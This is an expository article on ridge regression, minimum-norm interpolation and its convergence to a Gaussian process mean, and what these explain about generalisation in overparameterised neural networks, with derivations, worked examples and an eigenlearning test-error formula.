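# Ridge regression, its Gaussian process limit, and generalisation in overparameterised neural networks

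## Fitting more parameters than data points

Linear regression is the standard method for fitting a curve to measurements. Suppose an instrument takes 23 noisy readings of a signal over time, and an astronomer wants a smooth curve that reduces the noise and fills the gaps between readings. Linear regression models the curve as a weighted sum of fixed functions of time, such as sines and cosines or powers of *t*, and fits it by choosing the weights. The fixed functions are called basis functions, or features. The method is called linear because the curve depends linearly on the weights; the basis functions themselves can be nonlinear in *t*.

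Let n be the number of data points and p the number of basis functions, so that the model has p parameters, one weight for each function. If $g_j$ is the j-th basis function and $y_i$ the reading at time $t_i$, the model is

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_j\, g_j(t_i) + \text{noise}.$$

It is convenient to put the value of every basis function at every data point into a matrix X with n rows and p columns, $X_{ij} = g_j(t_i)$, and the readings into a column Y. The fitted values are then $X\beta$, and the method of least squares picks the parameters that make the sum of squared misses, $\|Y - X\beta\|^2$, as small as possible. When p is below n, and no basis function duplicates a combination of the others at the data points, there is exactly one answer:

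$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

The training error is the average squared error on the n data points. The test error is the expected error on new data from the same source, and it matters more to anyone who wants to use the curve. Adding basis functions never raises the training error of a least-squares fit, but it can easily raise the test error, because a curve flexible enough to fit the signal may also be flexible enough to fit the noise.

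### Infinitely many exact fits

Once p exceeds n, the matrix $X^\top X$ has no inverse and least squares no longer has a unique solution. VanderPlas, on the blog *Pythonic Perambulations*, gives the example of fitting a straight line, which has two parameters, to one point at (0.37, 0.95). Every line through the point has zero training error, including one with a slope of a billion and an intercept near minus 370 million. With n points and p parameters, there are likewise fewer equations than unknowns, so one can change the parameters in certain directions without moving the curve at any data point. The resulting exact fits agree at the data but can differ by any amount in between. Machine-learning researchers call such a model overparameterised, and they call a fit that passes through every training point, noise included, an interpolation.

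Ridge regression settles the matter by charging for large parameters. It minimises

$$\|Y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2,$$

where $\|\beta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters and λ is a positive number that the investigator chooses. The solution is

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

with I the identity matrix. Adding λ along the diagonal makes the matrix invertible whatever p may be, so there is always one answer. In the one-point example λ = 0.001 gives a slope of 0.309 and an intercept of 0.835, a modest line that misses the point by less than a thousandth.

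As λ shrinks to zero the miss disappears too, and what remains is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared parameters. This is the minimum-norm solution,

$$\hat\beta = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} Y,$$

which exists whenever the n rows of X are independent, as they almost always are when p is larger than n.

A curve with a small norm is not necessarily sensible. *Fitting very flexible models* (Hogg and Villar, 2021), a tutorial for scientists, fits 23 toy data points with 30, 73 and 2,049 sines and cosines. All three minimum-norm curves pass through every point, but they have very different shapes. With 2,049 functions, the curve drops to zero almost everywhere between the data. This happens because, for sines and cosines, the sum of squared parameters is proportional to the average square of the curve, so the minimum-norm fit stays as close to zero as it can while still passing through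 the data. The remedy is to multiply the basis functions by fixed factors, called feature weights, so that some functions, typically the slowly varying ones, can contribute to the curve with smaller parameters. In an overparameterised fit, these weights largely determine the shape of the curve.

### Kernels and Gaussian processes

Some algebra turns the ridge prediction into a form in which the basis functions appear only in sums of products, one function value at one input times the same function's value at another. Such a sum is a function of two inputs, and its name is a kernel:

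$$k(s,t) = \sum_{j} w_j\, g_j(s)\, g_j(t),$$

where the $w_j$ are the feature weights. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are from the point of view of the basis. A common example is $\exp(-\tfrac12 |s-t|^2)$, which is close to one for neighbouring inputs and close to zero for distant ones, and which corresponds to an infinite set of basis functions. The computation needs only the n by n table of kernel values between training points, so infinitely many basis functions cost no more than a few.

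Kernels also describe random functions. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. The random variables are the values of an unknown function at every possible input, and the kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With the example kernel above, a draw from the process is a smooth curve that fluctuates around zero and changes appreciably over a distance of about one unit.

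To see what data do to such a process, Rasmussen and Williams suggest imagining that one draws a great many random curves and throws away each one that misses the observed points. The survivors pinch together at the data and fan out in the gaps. Their average is the Gaussian process mean, and Gaussian algebra gives it in one step, with no drawing or rejecting:

$$\bar f(t) = \mathbf{k}_t^\top K^{-1} Y.$$

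K is the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_t$ lists the kernel values between the new input t and each training input. If the readings are noisy, curves that pass near the points are also kept, and $K + \lambda I$ replaces K, where λ is the noise variance. Hogg and Villar derive the same mean from a minimum-norm fit by weighting its features and letting p grow without limit.

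### The textbook rule and the random-label experiment

Statistics teaching long discouraged such fits. VanderPlas states the rule bluntly as "you can't fit a model with more parameters than data points", and calls it widespread and incorrect. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman wrote more cautiously in chapter 7 of their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* that a model with zero training error is overfit and "will typically generalize poorly".

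*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theory behind this advice for philosophers. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error for a whole class of functions at once. The bound depends on the capacity of the class, roughly its ability to fit any labels. It guarantees that the gap will probably be small for a class of low capacity, but gives no such guarantee for a class that can fit anything.

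A simple calculation supports the textbook rule. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and someone measures again at exactly the same inputs. A perfect predictor would have a mean squared error of σ², but any curve that passes through the old readings also copies their noise, so its error is 2σ². Shalizi gives this argument in the notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024) and notes that it covers only the old inputs; at new inputs, some exact fits do much better than others. Exceptions to the rule had long been known. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training example, memorises its data completely, yet with unlimited data its error is at most twice the best achievable (under mild smoothness assumptions). Shalizi nonetheless recalls finding the success of interpolating neural networks weird, "even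 disturbing".

The experiment that made the problem famous appears in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). It used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. One of the networks had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 per training image. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the true labels, then again with the same settings on random labels. They also tried it with and without two common aids to generalisation, random cropping of the images and weight decay, which is a ridge penalty on the network's parameters.

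| Training labels | Random cropping and weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Both on | 100% | 89.05% |
| True | Both off | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | Both off | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the network that had memorised random labels had, as expected, learned nothing useful. It was surprising that the network could memorise them at all, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger dataset with over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of random labels.

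Only the labels changed between the runs, so an explanation based solely on the network's size, its architecture or the training method would apply equally to the run that failed to generalise. Training also reached functions that fit meaningless labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this rules out restoring the classical guarantee by arguing that training can reach only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the architecture can express. The classical theorems are still true, but they give conditions that guarantee good generalisation, and these networks generalise without meeting them.

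The evidence that explicit regularisation is dispensable is less clear-cut. On CIFAR-10, switching off both aids lowered test accuracy by about three points. On ImageNet, switching off all of them lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, a large loss but still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers help but are unlikely to be the fundamental reason why networks generalise. Two of them, Hardt and Recht, later wrote a textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), in which they more or less reverse the old advice and tell students that more parameters often improve generalisation.

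The same 2016 paper also contains an early attempt to understand networks through linear fits. If stochastic gradient descent (the usual training method, which adjusts the parameters after each example or small batch) trains a linear model from zero and reaches an exact fit, that fit is the minimum-norm solution. The training method can therefore act as a regulariser even without an added penalty. Zhang and colleagues then tried exact kernel fits on CIFAR-10. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels had a test error of 46%. Preprocessing the images with 32,000 random, untrained filters reduced the error to 17%, and adding a ridge penalty reduced it to 15%. Their small network, also trained without random cropping, had an error of about 14%, so a fit with a fixed basis came surprisingly close, at least to this network on this data set.

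However, they did not think the norm was the explanation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, better preprocessing halved the test error of the exact kernel fit from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Minimising the norm selects one fit among those that share a basis, but the norm is a poor guide when the basis changes, as it does with new preprocessing.

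### The claim for very flexible models

In a January 2021 preprint for working scientists, Hogg and Villar argued that "suitably regularized models with enormous numbers of parameters generalize well", and that overfitting is not mainly a matter of having too many parameters. If the basis and the regularisation are chosen correctly, they explain, the least-squares fit becomes the mean of a Gaussian process as p goes to infinity. Scientists who use Gaussian processes are therefore already fitting infinitely many parameters, and Hogg and Villar count the success of those methods as strong evidence against the "folk rule" that a model should have fewer parameters than data points. They accept that the rule has some basis, since predictions can become terrible when p is close to n (the peak in the curve known as double descent). They were slightly more cautious in the journal version, *Fitting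 Very Flexible Models* (2021), where they changed their description of choosing far more parameters than data points from "often valuable" to "can be valuable".

Hogg and Villar limit themselves to interpolating and denoising data, and by interpolation they mean filling in values between measurements. Typical tasks are calibrating a spectrograph or removing a slow trend from a star's recorded brightness. The investigator chooses the basis before fitting and cares only about the predictions, not the individual parameters. Hogg and Villar describe regressions on images or video, where every pixel can be a feature, as related but outside their subject. Their only remark about deep learning, in the closing discussion, is that the high-level lessons carry over. They do not argue for this, which is reasonable in a tutorial on curve fitting.

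The remark still deserves to be taken seriously, because the last step of a neural network typically computes a weighted sum of features, as the astronomer's curve does. But training also adjusts the earlier layers, which compute those features, so the basis can change during the fit. This raises the question of whether the theory of ridge fits explains why large networks generalise or leaves out something essential.

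Researchers have given four main answers to why neural networks with more parameters than data points can generalise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions is enough, and that polynomials and Gaussian processes can have this preference too. A second answer, surveyed by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) in *Deep learning*, is that under suitable conditions the features of very wide networks barely change in training, so the network is in effect a ridge or minimum-norm fit with a kernel fixed at the start. Many other researchers hold that networks generalise well because they learn their own basis from the data, which a fixed kernel cannot do. The fourth view combines the second and third by treating a trained network as a ridge fit whose kernel is learned in training.

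## How a weighted ridge fit becomes a Gaussian process mean

The result that Hogg and Villar rely on takes about a page of algebra, most of it for fits with a finite number of parameters p. Only one step takes p to infinity. Several steps use assumptions about how the investigator sets up the fit, which determine whether the result can apply to a neural network.

### The weighted ridge solution

Suppose the investigator gives each basis function $g_j$ a positive feature weight $w_j$ and applies ordinary ridge regression to the rescaled functions $\sqrt{w_j}\,g_j$. If $\beta_j$ is still the coefficient of the original function $g_j$, the parameter of the rescaled function is $\beta_j/\sqrt{w_j}$, and the fit minimises

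$$\|Y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{\beta_j^2}{w_j}.$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every $\beta_j$ is zero. Let W be the diagonal matrix with the weights on its diagonal. The condition is then

$$X^\top (Y - X\beta) = \lambda W^{-1}\beta.$$

Collecting the terms in β gives p equations in p unknowns, whose solution is $\hat\beta = (X^\top X + \lambda W^{-1})^{-1}X^\top Y$. When every weight equals one, this is the ordinary ridge formula.

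### Trading p equations for n

There is another route to the same answer, through the residuals, which are the differences between the readings and the fitted values. Let α be the column of n residuals divided by λ:

$$\alpha = \frac{Y - X\beta}{\lambda}.$$

The condition for the minimum now reads $\beta = W X^\top \alpha$. Putting this back into the definition of α gives $\lambda\alpha = Y - XWX^\top\alpha$, or

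$$(XWX^\top + \lambda I)\,\alpha = Y,$$

which is n equations in n unknowns, however large p may be. Many textbooks get here by quoting a general formula for matrix inverses, the Woodbury identity. Greengard, Rachh and Barnett (2022), in *Equispaced Fourier representations for efficient Gaussian process regression*, give a short direct proof along the lines above.

The entry of $XWX^\top$ for the data points $t_i$ and $t_{i'}$ is $\sum_j w_j\, g_j(t_i)\, g_j(t_{i'})$, the weighted sum of products that defines a kernel. Write $k_p$ for this kernel with p terms, $K_p$ for its n by n table at the training inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_{p,t}$ for its values between a new input t and each training input. The predicted curve is

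$$f_p(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k_p(t,t_i) = \mathbf{k}_{p,t}^\top (K_p + \lambda I)^{-1} Y.$$

So the curve is a sum of n kernel functions, one per datum, each multiplied by that datum's residual over λ.

Solving m equations directly takes on the order of m³ operations, so Hogg and Villar advise solving whichever system is smaller. Greengard and colleagues use the identity in the opposite direction, starting from a kernel. They have too many data points to solve the n by n system, which becomes impractical on a single machine beyond roughly 10,000 points, so they approximate the kernel by a weighted sum of sines and cosines and solve for the coefficients. With this method they fitted a billion data points in two dimensions in two minutes on a desktop computer.

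### Letting p grow

For a given data set, the prediction at t depends on p only through the numbers in $K_p$ and $\mathbf{k}_{p,t}$, of which there are n² and n. Suppose that $k_p(s,t)$ converges to some $k(s,t)$ as p grows. Then each of these numbers converges. The matrix $K + \lambda I$ is invertible for any positive λ, because a kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the inverse of a matrix varies continuously with its entries. Hence

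$$\lim_{p\to\infty} f_p(t) = \mathbf{k}_t^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} Y.$$

This completes the proof, which also bounds the error from using a finite basis. For a given data set and λ, if $k_p$ is always within ε of its limit, the prediction differs from the Gaussian process mean by at most a constant times ε, though the constant grows as λ shrinks.

Exact fits, with λ = 0, require K itself to be invertible. Li (2020) treats this case in *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation*. Li assumes that the basis functions are continuous and orthonormal, meaning that the product of two different functions averages to zero and the square of each averages to one. Li also assumes that the weights shrink to zero and that the kernel sum converges uniformly, so that one value of p gives a good approximation for all pairs of inputs. Under these conditions, Li proves that the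 minimum-norm fit converges to the exact kernel fit over the whole domain, whatever the readings are.

The sum converges if the basis functions share a common bound and the weights have a finite sum. For an orthonormal basis, a bounded limiting kernel also requires the weights to have a finite sum, because the average of $k(t,t)$ over the domain equals that sum. Weights that fall off as 1/j² meet this condition, but 1/j is too slow. Li notes that with equal weights, the sum for sines and cosines on a circle does not converge even pointwise. In more dimensions there are more functions at each frequency, so the weights have to fall faster. If they fall off as the frequency to the power −2r, Li's condition for sines and cosines in d dimensions is that r exceeds d/2.

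### An example by hand

Let the inputs lie between 0 and 1, let the basis functions be $g_j(t) = \sqrt2\sin(j\pi t)$, and let the weights be $w_j = 1/(j\pi)^2$. The limiting kernel is

$$k(s,t) = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{2\sin(j\pi s)\sin(j\pi t)}{(j\pi)^2} = \min(s,t) - st.$$

Multiplying $\min(s,t) - st$ by $\sin(j\pi t)$ and integrating over $t$ gives $\sin(j\pi s)/(j\pi)^2$, so $g_j$ is an eigenfunction of this kernel with eigenvalue $w_j$. By Mercer's theorem, the kernel is therefore the sum of its eigenfunctions' products, weighted by the eigenvalues. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem for continuous kernels on a bounded interval. As a check, the weights add up to 1/6, which is also the average of $k(t,t) = t(1-t)$ over the interval.

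Now suppose there is a single reading, y = 1 at t = 1/2, and no ridge penalty beyond the vanishing one that selects the minimum-norm fit. $K_p$ is then one number, and the prediction is a ratio:

$$f_p(t) = \frac{k_p(t,\tfrac12)}{k_p(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)}.$$

The functions with even j are zero at t = 1/2, so they cannot help to reach the datum and the fit gives them no weight. With p = 3, that leaves the first and third functions. The first is nine times cheaper than the third, and the two share the height of the datum in the ratio nine to one:

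$$f_3(t) = 0.9\sin(\pi t) - 0.1\sin(3\pi t).$$

At t = 1/2 the two terms add up to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, as they should. At t = 1/4 both sines equal 0.707, and the prediction is 0.707 × 0.8 = 0.566. The same calculation for other values of p, and for equal weights, gives these predictions at t = 1/4:

| Number of functions p | Weights 1/(jπ)² | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.566 | 0 |
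| 5 | 0.521 | −0.236 |
| 7 | 0.525 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.502 | −0.014 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0 |

With the decaying weights, the limiting curve is a tent that rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at the data point, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. With equal weights, the curve still passes through the data point for every p, but its value at t = 1/4 is $k_p(\tfrac14,\tfrac12)/k_p(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The numerator stays between −1.42 and 1.42, while the denominator equals p + 1 for odd p, so the ratio tends to zero. The same happens at every other t except the data point, so the limiting curve is 1 there and 0 everywhere else.

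A ridge penalty lowers the tent-shaped fit. The kernel's value at the data point is 1/4, so with λ = 1/4 the prediction there is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.5 instead of 1, and the prediction at t = 1/4 is 0.25.

### The ridge penalty as noise variance

So far nothing has been random. The Gaussian process appears once the investigator treats the parameters as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. Let each $\beta_j$ be an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance $w_j$. The curve $f(t) = \sum_j \beta_j g_j(t)$ is then a Gaussian process, because weighted sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, and the covariance of $f(s)$ and $f(t)$ is $\sum_j w_j g_j(s) g_j(t) = k_p(s,t)$. If the readings carry independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², Bayes' rule makes the probability density of the parameters, given the data, proportional to

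$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\|Y - X\beta\|^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_{j} \frac{\beta_j^2}{w_j}\Big]\right).$$

The expression in square brackets is the ridge objective with λ equal to the noise variance σ². The density peaks where this objective is smallest, and a Gaussian density peaks at its mean, so the ridge fit is the Gaussian process mean.

The weighted ridge fit is the mean of a Gaussian process for every p, finite or infinite. With three sines, the process is very restricted, because its random curves are all combinations of those sines. As p grows, it becomes one that can follow any set of readings.

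The scale of λ depends on convention. Kanagawa and colleagues average the squared errors instead of summing them, so they obtain λ = σ²/n. They trace the equivalence back to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. Multiplying λ and all the weights by the same number leaves the fit unchanged. The overall size of the weights makes no difference in an exact fit, but it does when there is noise, because the fit then depends on the size of the kernel relative to the noise.

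The Gaussian process gives a variance around the mean, which the ridge fit alone does not. In the example with one exact datum, the variance at t = 1/4 is 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8, a standard deviation of about 0.35 around the prediction of 0.5. Kanagawa and colleagues show that this standard deviation also has a non-probabilistic meaning. It is the largest error that the exact fit can make at t = 1/4 if the true curve has a penalty $\sum_j \beta_j^2/w_j$ of at most one.

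The mean also looks unlike the curves it averages. In a random draw from the process, each term $\beta_j^2/w_j$ is the square of a standard Gaussian variable and equals one on average, so the draw's total penalty grows without bound as p increases. The tent has a penalty of exactly 4. Typical draws are jagged paths that start and end at zero, but their average given the datum consists of two straight lines. Anyone who models the truth as a draw from this process should therefore expect it to be rougher than the fit.

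### Hogg and Villar's experiments

For their 23 toy data points Hogg and Villar use sines and cosines whose frequencies ω are multiples of π/3. They weight each function by

$$w(\omega) = \frac{1}{(1 + \ell^2\omega^2)^2}, \qquad \ell = 0.05,$$

so a function with frequency 20 has a quarter of the weight of the constant function, and one with frequency 100 has less than a six-hundredth. They chose this form because its Fourier transform is known. It is proportional to

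$$\left(1 + \frac{|s-t|}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{|s-t|}{\ell}\right),$$

the Matérn 3/2 kernel, one of a family of kernels in wide use in spatial statistics. With 1,024 weighted functions, the exact fit and the mean of the Gaussian process with this kernel are practically the same curve. Without the weights, the fit collapses towards zero between the data, as the one-datum curve does.

If only p grows, the sum of sines and cosines converges to a periodic kernel, made up of copies of the Matérn kernel six units apart, because sines and cosines whose frequencies are multiples of π/3 all repeat after six units. To remove the copies, Hogg and Villar also let the spacing between frequencies shrink. The copies hardly matter in their experiment, because the data cover only about a quarter of a period and the kernel is almost zero beyond a few multiples of 0.05. Barnett, Greengard and Rachh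 (2023), in *Uniform approximation of common Gaussian process kernels using equispaced Fourier grids*, bound the error of this kind of approximation for the Matérn and Gaussian kernels, with separate bounds for the error from the frequency spacing and the error from stopping at a highest frequency.

Hogg and Villar then measure how well such fits predict, using leave-one-out cross-validation. They drop one data point, fit the other 22, record the squared error at the missing point, and repeat this for each point. They leave the first and last points out of the average, since predicting those would be extrapolation. For exact fits with the weighted features, the error is moderate when p is small, rises by several orders of magnitude near p = n, and falls again when p is large. Beyond some p it stops changing, because the weights of the additional functions are too small to affect the fit.

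The peak comes from the matrix inverse. When p is close to n, the matrix has some eigenvalues very close to zero, so inverting it greatly amplifies certain combinations of the readings, along with their noise. In the toy problem, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is too large for a computer's ordinary arithmetic to resolve for every p between about 12 and 50. A ridge penalty adds λ to each eigenvalue, so none is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.1, Hogg and Villar's curve has no peak.

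The experiment is good evidence that a very large p need not do harm. It is weaker evidence that a large p is better than a small one, because it uses one small artificial data set, which fits with few functions also predict well. Li gives a somewhat stronger test with the function $1/(1+100x^2)$, a classic hard case for interpolation, sampled without noise at 35 random points. Averaged over 100 such samples, the error again peaks near p = 35. Beyond the peak, the outcome depends on the weights. With the two steepest weightings Li tried, the overparameterised fits beat the best fit with fewer functions than points, while the unweighted fit oscillated wildly.

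### Stationary kernels and random features

The Matérn kernel depends only on the distance between its two inputs. Such a kernel is stationary: it treats every part of the input range alike, which suits an astronomer who has no reason to expect the signal to behave differently on Tuesday. Sines and cosines produce stationary kernels because of the identity

$$\cos\omega s\,\cos\omega t + \sin\omega s\,\sin\omega t = \cos\omega(s-t),$$

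provided that the sine and the cosine of each frequency have the same weight. The weights then determine the shape of the kernel, and faster decay gives smoother curves. Conversely, by Bochner's theorem, a continuous function of $s-t$ is a valid kernel if its Fourier transform is nowhere negative, and that transform supplies the weights.

Most other bases do not have this property. Polynomials and wavelets lead to kernels that vary with position. Sines without their cosines do too, since $2\sin\omega s\,\sin\omega t = \cos\omega(s-t) - \cos\omega(s+t)$ and the last term depends on where the inputs are. In the worked example, the variance $t(1-t)$ is largest in the middle and zero at both ends. A sine basis can still approximate a stationary kernel if the ends of the interval are far from the data. Solin and Särkkä (2014), in *Hilbert Space Methods for Reduced-Rank Gaussian Process Regression*,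 do this in any number of dimensions, with functions that reduce to such sines on an interval, and show that the approximation becomes exact as both the domain and the number of functions grow. On a sphere, the spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines. If the weights depend only on the degree of the harmonic, the kernel depends only on the angle between two points.

There is also a random route to the same limit, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. Instead of taking evenly spaced frequencies and weighting them, one draws frequencies at random, with probability proportional to the weight function, and gives all the resulting features the same weight. *Data Dependent Kernel Approximation using Pseudo Random Fourier Features* (2017) gives the features explicitly as

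$$g_j(t) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}\,\cos(\omega_j t + b_j),$$

where the phase $b_j$ is uniform between 0 and 2π. The product of one feature's values at s and t is

$$\frac1p\Big[\cos\omega_j(s-t) + \cos\big(\omega_j(s+t) + 2b_j\big)\Big].$$

The second cosine averages to zero over the random phase. Averaging the first over the random frequencies gives the Fourier transform of their probability density, which is the kernel, scaled so that $k(t,t) = 1$. By the law of large numbers, the sum of p such products converges to $k(s,t)$, with a typical error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt p$. Equal weights work here because high frequencies are sampled rarely instead of being penalised more heavily.

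Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020) prove in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* that, with finitely many Gaussian random features, the fit averaged over the random draw is close to a kernel ridge fit with an effective penalty larger than the chosen λ. The effective penalty falls to λ as the number of features p grows.

### What the proof covers and what it assumes

The convergence proof does not depend on the true function behind the readings, so even if the 23 readings were pure noise, the fits would converge to the Gaussian process mean for that noise. Li concludes that as p grows, the prediction error of the fit tends to that of the limiting kernel fit. Adding parameters eventually helps if this limiting error is lower than the error of the smallest basis that can fit the data, and eventually hurts if it is higher.

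Good prediction therefore also requires weights that suit the function being learned. Xie, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Overparameterization and generalization error*, calculate the expected error exactly for random periodic functions with D frequencies, observed without noise at n evenly spaced points. If one fits all D frequencies with equal weights, the expected squared error is 1 − n/D times the error from predicting zero everywhere. With 64 points and 1,024 frequencies, it is 94% of that error, however smooth the function is. Xie and colleagues also prove that if the true coefficients decay fast enough, a fit with p > n that favours low frequencies has a lower expected error than any fit with fewer functions than points. Hogg and Villar's success with the Matérn weighting is another example of weights suiting the function, since their toy data come from a smooth curve.

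The derivation itself rests on these assumptions:

- The kernel sum converges. This rules out equal weights on an infinite orthonormal basis.
- The noise is independent and Gaussian, with the same variance for every reading. Only the interpretation as a Gaussian process mean needs this; the algebra does not. If the variances differ but are known, a diagonal matrix of variances replaces $\lambda I$.
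- The fit minimises squared error plus a weighted ridge penalty. With the logistic loss, a common choice for classification, the solution is still a sum of n kernel functions, but it has no closed formula and is the peak of the probability distribution, not its mean. A penalty on the absolute values of the parameters destroys the kernel form altogether.
- The model is linear in its parameters. If the investigator also fits the frequency of a sine, for example, the condition for the minimum is no longer a linear equation, and the step from p equations to n fails.
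- The investigator fixes the basis functions and their weights before seeing the readings. K then does not depend on Y, and doubling every reading doubles the curve. Hogg and Villar relax this slightly by recommending cross-validation to choose p, λ and the shape of the weights, and they warn that on a small data set one can overfit the cross-validation too. Training a neural network relaxes it much further, since the kernel then changes along with the basis.

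## What decides whether such a fit predicts well

The convergence proof identifies the curve that a very large fit approaches, but not how far that curve is from the true function. That distance depends on whether the true function is one that the kernel penalises only lightly. A formula for the average test error makes this precise. It goes back to work on Gaussian processes around 2000, and several groups have since derived equivalent versions in different ways. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) derives it with little more than linear algebra.

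### The test-error formula

Suppose the training and test inputs are independent random draws from the same distribution. Let $\varphi_j$ be the kernel's orthonormal eigenfunctions and $\mu_j$ their eigenvalues, so that averaging $k(s,t)\varphi_j(t)$ over $t$ gives $\mu_j\varphi_j(s)$, as it did for the sines in the earlier example. The eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, are the kernel's spectrum. If the investigator builds the kernel from an orthonormal basis, the eigenvalues are the feature weights.

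The true function has an expansion in the same eigenfunctions, $f(t) = \sum_j v_j\varphi_j(t)$, and $v_j^2$ is the amount of signal on component j. Each reading is $f(t)$ plus independent noise of variance σ². For ridge regression with penalty λ, the formula begins with a number κ that solves

$$\sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa} + \frac{\lambda}{\kappa} = n.$$

It then gives each component a learnability,

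$$L_j = \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa},$$

and the test error, averaged over data sets, is approximately

$$E = \frac{n}{n-\sum_j L_j^2}\Big(\sum_j (1-L_j)^2 v_j^2 + \sigma^2\Big).$$

The number κ is a threshold on the eigenvalues. On average over data sets, the fitted coefficient of $\varphi_j$ is $L_j v_j$. If $\mu_j$ is far above κ, $L_j$ is close to one and the fit recovers nearly all of component j. If $\mu_j$ is far below κ, the fit recovers almost none of it. More data lowers κ, and a larger λ raises it.

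The sum of the learnabilities is the effective dimension of the fit, roughly the number of components that it estimates from the data. The equation for κ sets this sum equal to n − λ/κ, so without a penalty the effective dimension is n, even if the model has infinitely many parameters. This total of n is exact for every data set and every kernel with an invertible K. Suppose the model is fitted to noiseless values of $\varphi_j$. The coefficient of $\varphi_j$ in the fit is then $\mu_j\Phi_j^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi_j$, where $\Phi_j$ is the column of values of $\varphi_j$ at the training inputs. Since K is, by Mercer's theorem, the sum of the matrices $\mu_j\Phi_j\Phi_j^\top$, adding these coefficients over j gives the trace of $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}K$. At λ = 0 this is the trace of the identity matrix, which is n. With a penalty it is n minus λ times the trace of $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Comparing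 this with n − λ/κ shows that κ is approximately one over the trace of $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which can be computed from the training inputs alone.

The bracket in the formula for E contains the signal that the fit misses and the noise in the new reading, which no predictor can avoid. The factor in front accounts for the error from estimating coefficients from finite data. Simon and colleagues find that the fitted coefficient of $\varphi_j$ has variance $E L_j^2/n$ across data sets. This variance is proportional to the test error E because unlearned signal disturbs the other coefficients just as noise does. The test error is therefore the bracket plus $E\sum_j L_j^2/n$, and solving for E gives the factor. The factor is also the test error of the fit when there is no signal and the noise variance is one, so it measures how much the method overfits pure noise.

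### A worked case

Let the eigenvalues be $\mu_j = 1/j^2$. Up to a constant factor, this is the spectrum of the kernel whose exact fits are straight-line interpolations. Take ten data points, noise variance one, and a signal of size one on the first component only. The sum in the equation for κ has a closed form,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{1+\kappa j^2} = \frac12\Big(\frac{\pi}{\sqrt\kappa}\coth\frac{\pi}{\sqrt\kappa} - 1\Big),$$

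and for small κ the hyperbolic cotangent is practically one. Without a ridge penalty the sum must equal 10, so π/√κ = 21 and κ = 0.0224. The first component then has a learnability of 0.98 and the tenth 0.31. About 3.8 of the ten units of learnability go to components beyond the tenth. The sum of the squared learnabilities is 4.75, which makes the factor 10/5.25 = 1.905. The unlearned signal adds only 0.0005 to the bracket, and the test error is 1.906.

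The best possible error is 1, and predicting zero everywhere would give 2. The exact fit learns 98% of the signal but does hardly better than predicting zero, because it also fits the noise. A penalty of λ = 1.84 raises κ to 0.25 and cuts the effective dimension to 2.64. The first component's learnability falls to 0.8, which leaves 0.04 of the signal unlearned, but the factor falls to 1.120 and the test error to 1.165. The best penalty, about 2.3, gives a test error of 1.162.

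Moving the same signal to the tenth component changes the result completely:

| Fit | κ | Factor | Test error, signal on component 1 | Test error, signal on component 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ridge penalty | 0.0224 | 1.905 | 1.906 | 2.815 |
| λ = 1.84 | 0.25 | 1.120 | 1.165 | 2.155 |
| Predict zero | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When the signal is on the tenth component, both fits do worse than predicting zero. A larger penalty helps only by shrinking the fit towards zero, and even the best penalty gives an error just below 2. The last two columns have the same number of parameters, the same noise and the same amount of signal.

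### When the formula holds

The derivation needs random inputs, in addition to the assumptions behind the convergence proof. It also treats the eigenfunctions' values at a random input as independent Gaussian variables, which cannot be literally true. In the example with sines, a single number t determines all of these values.

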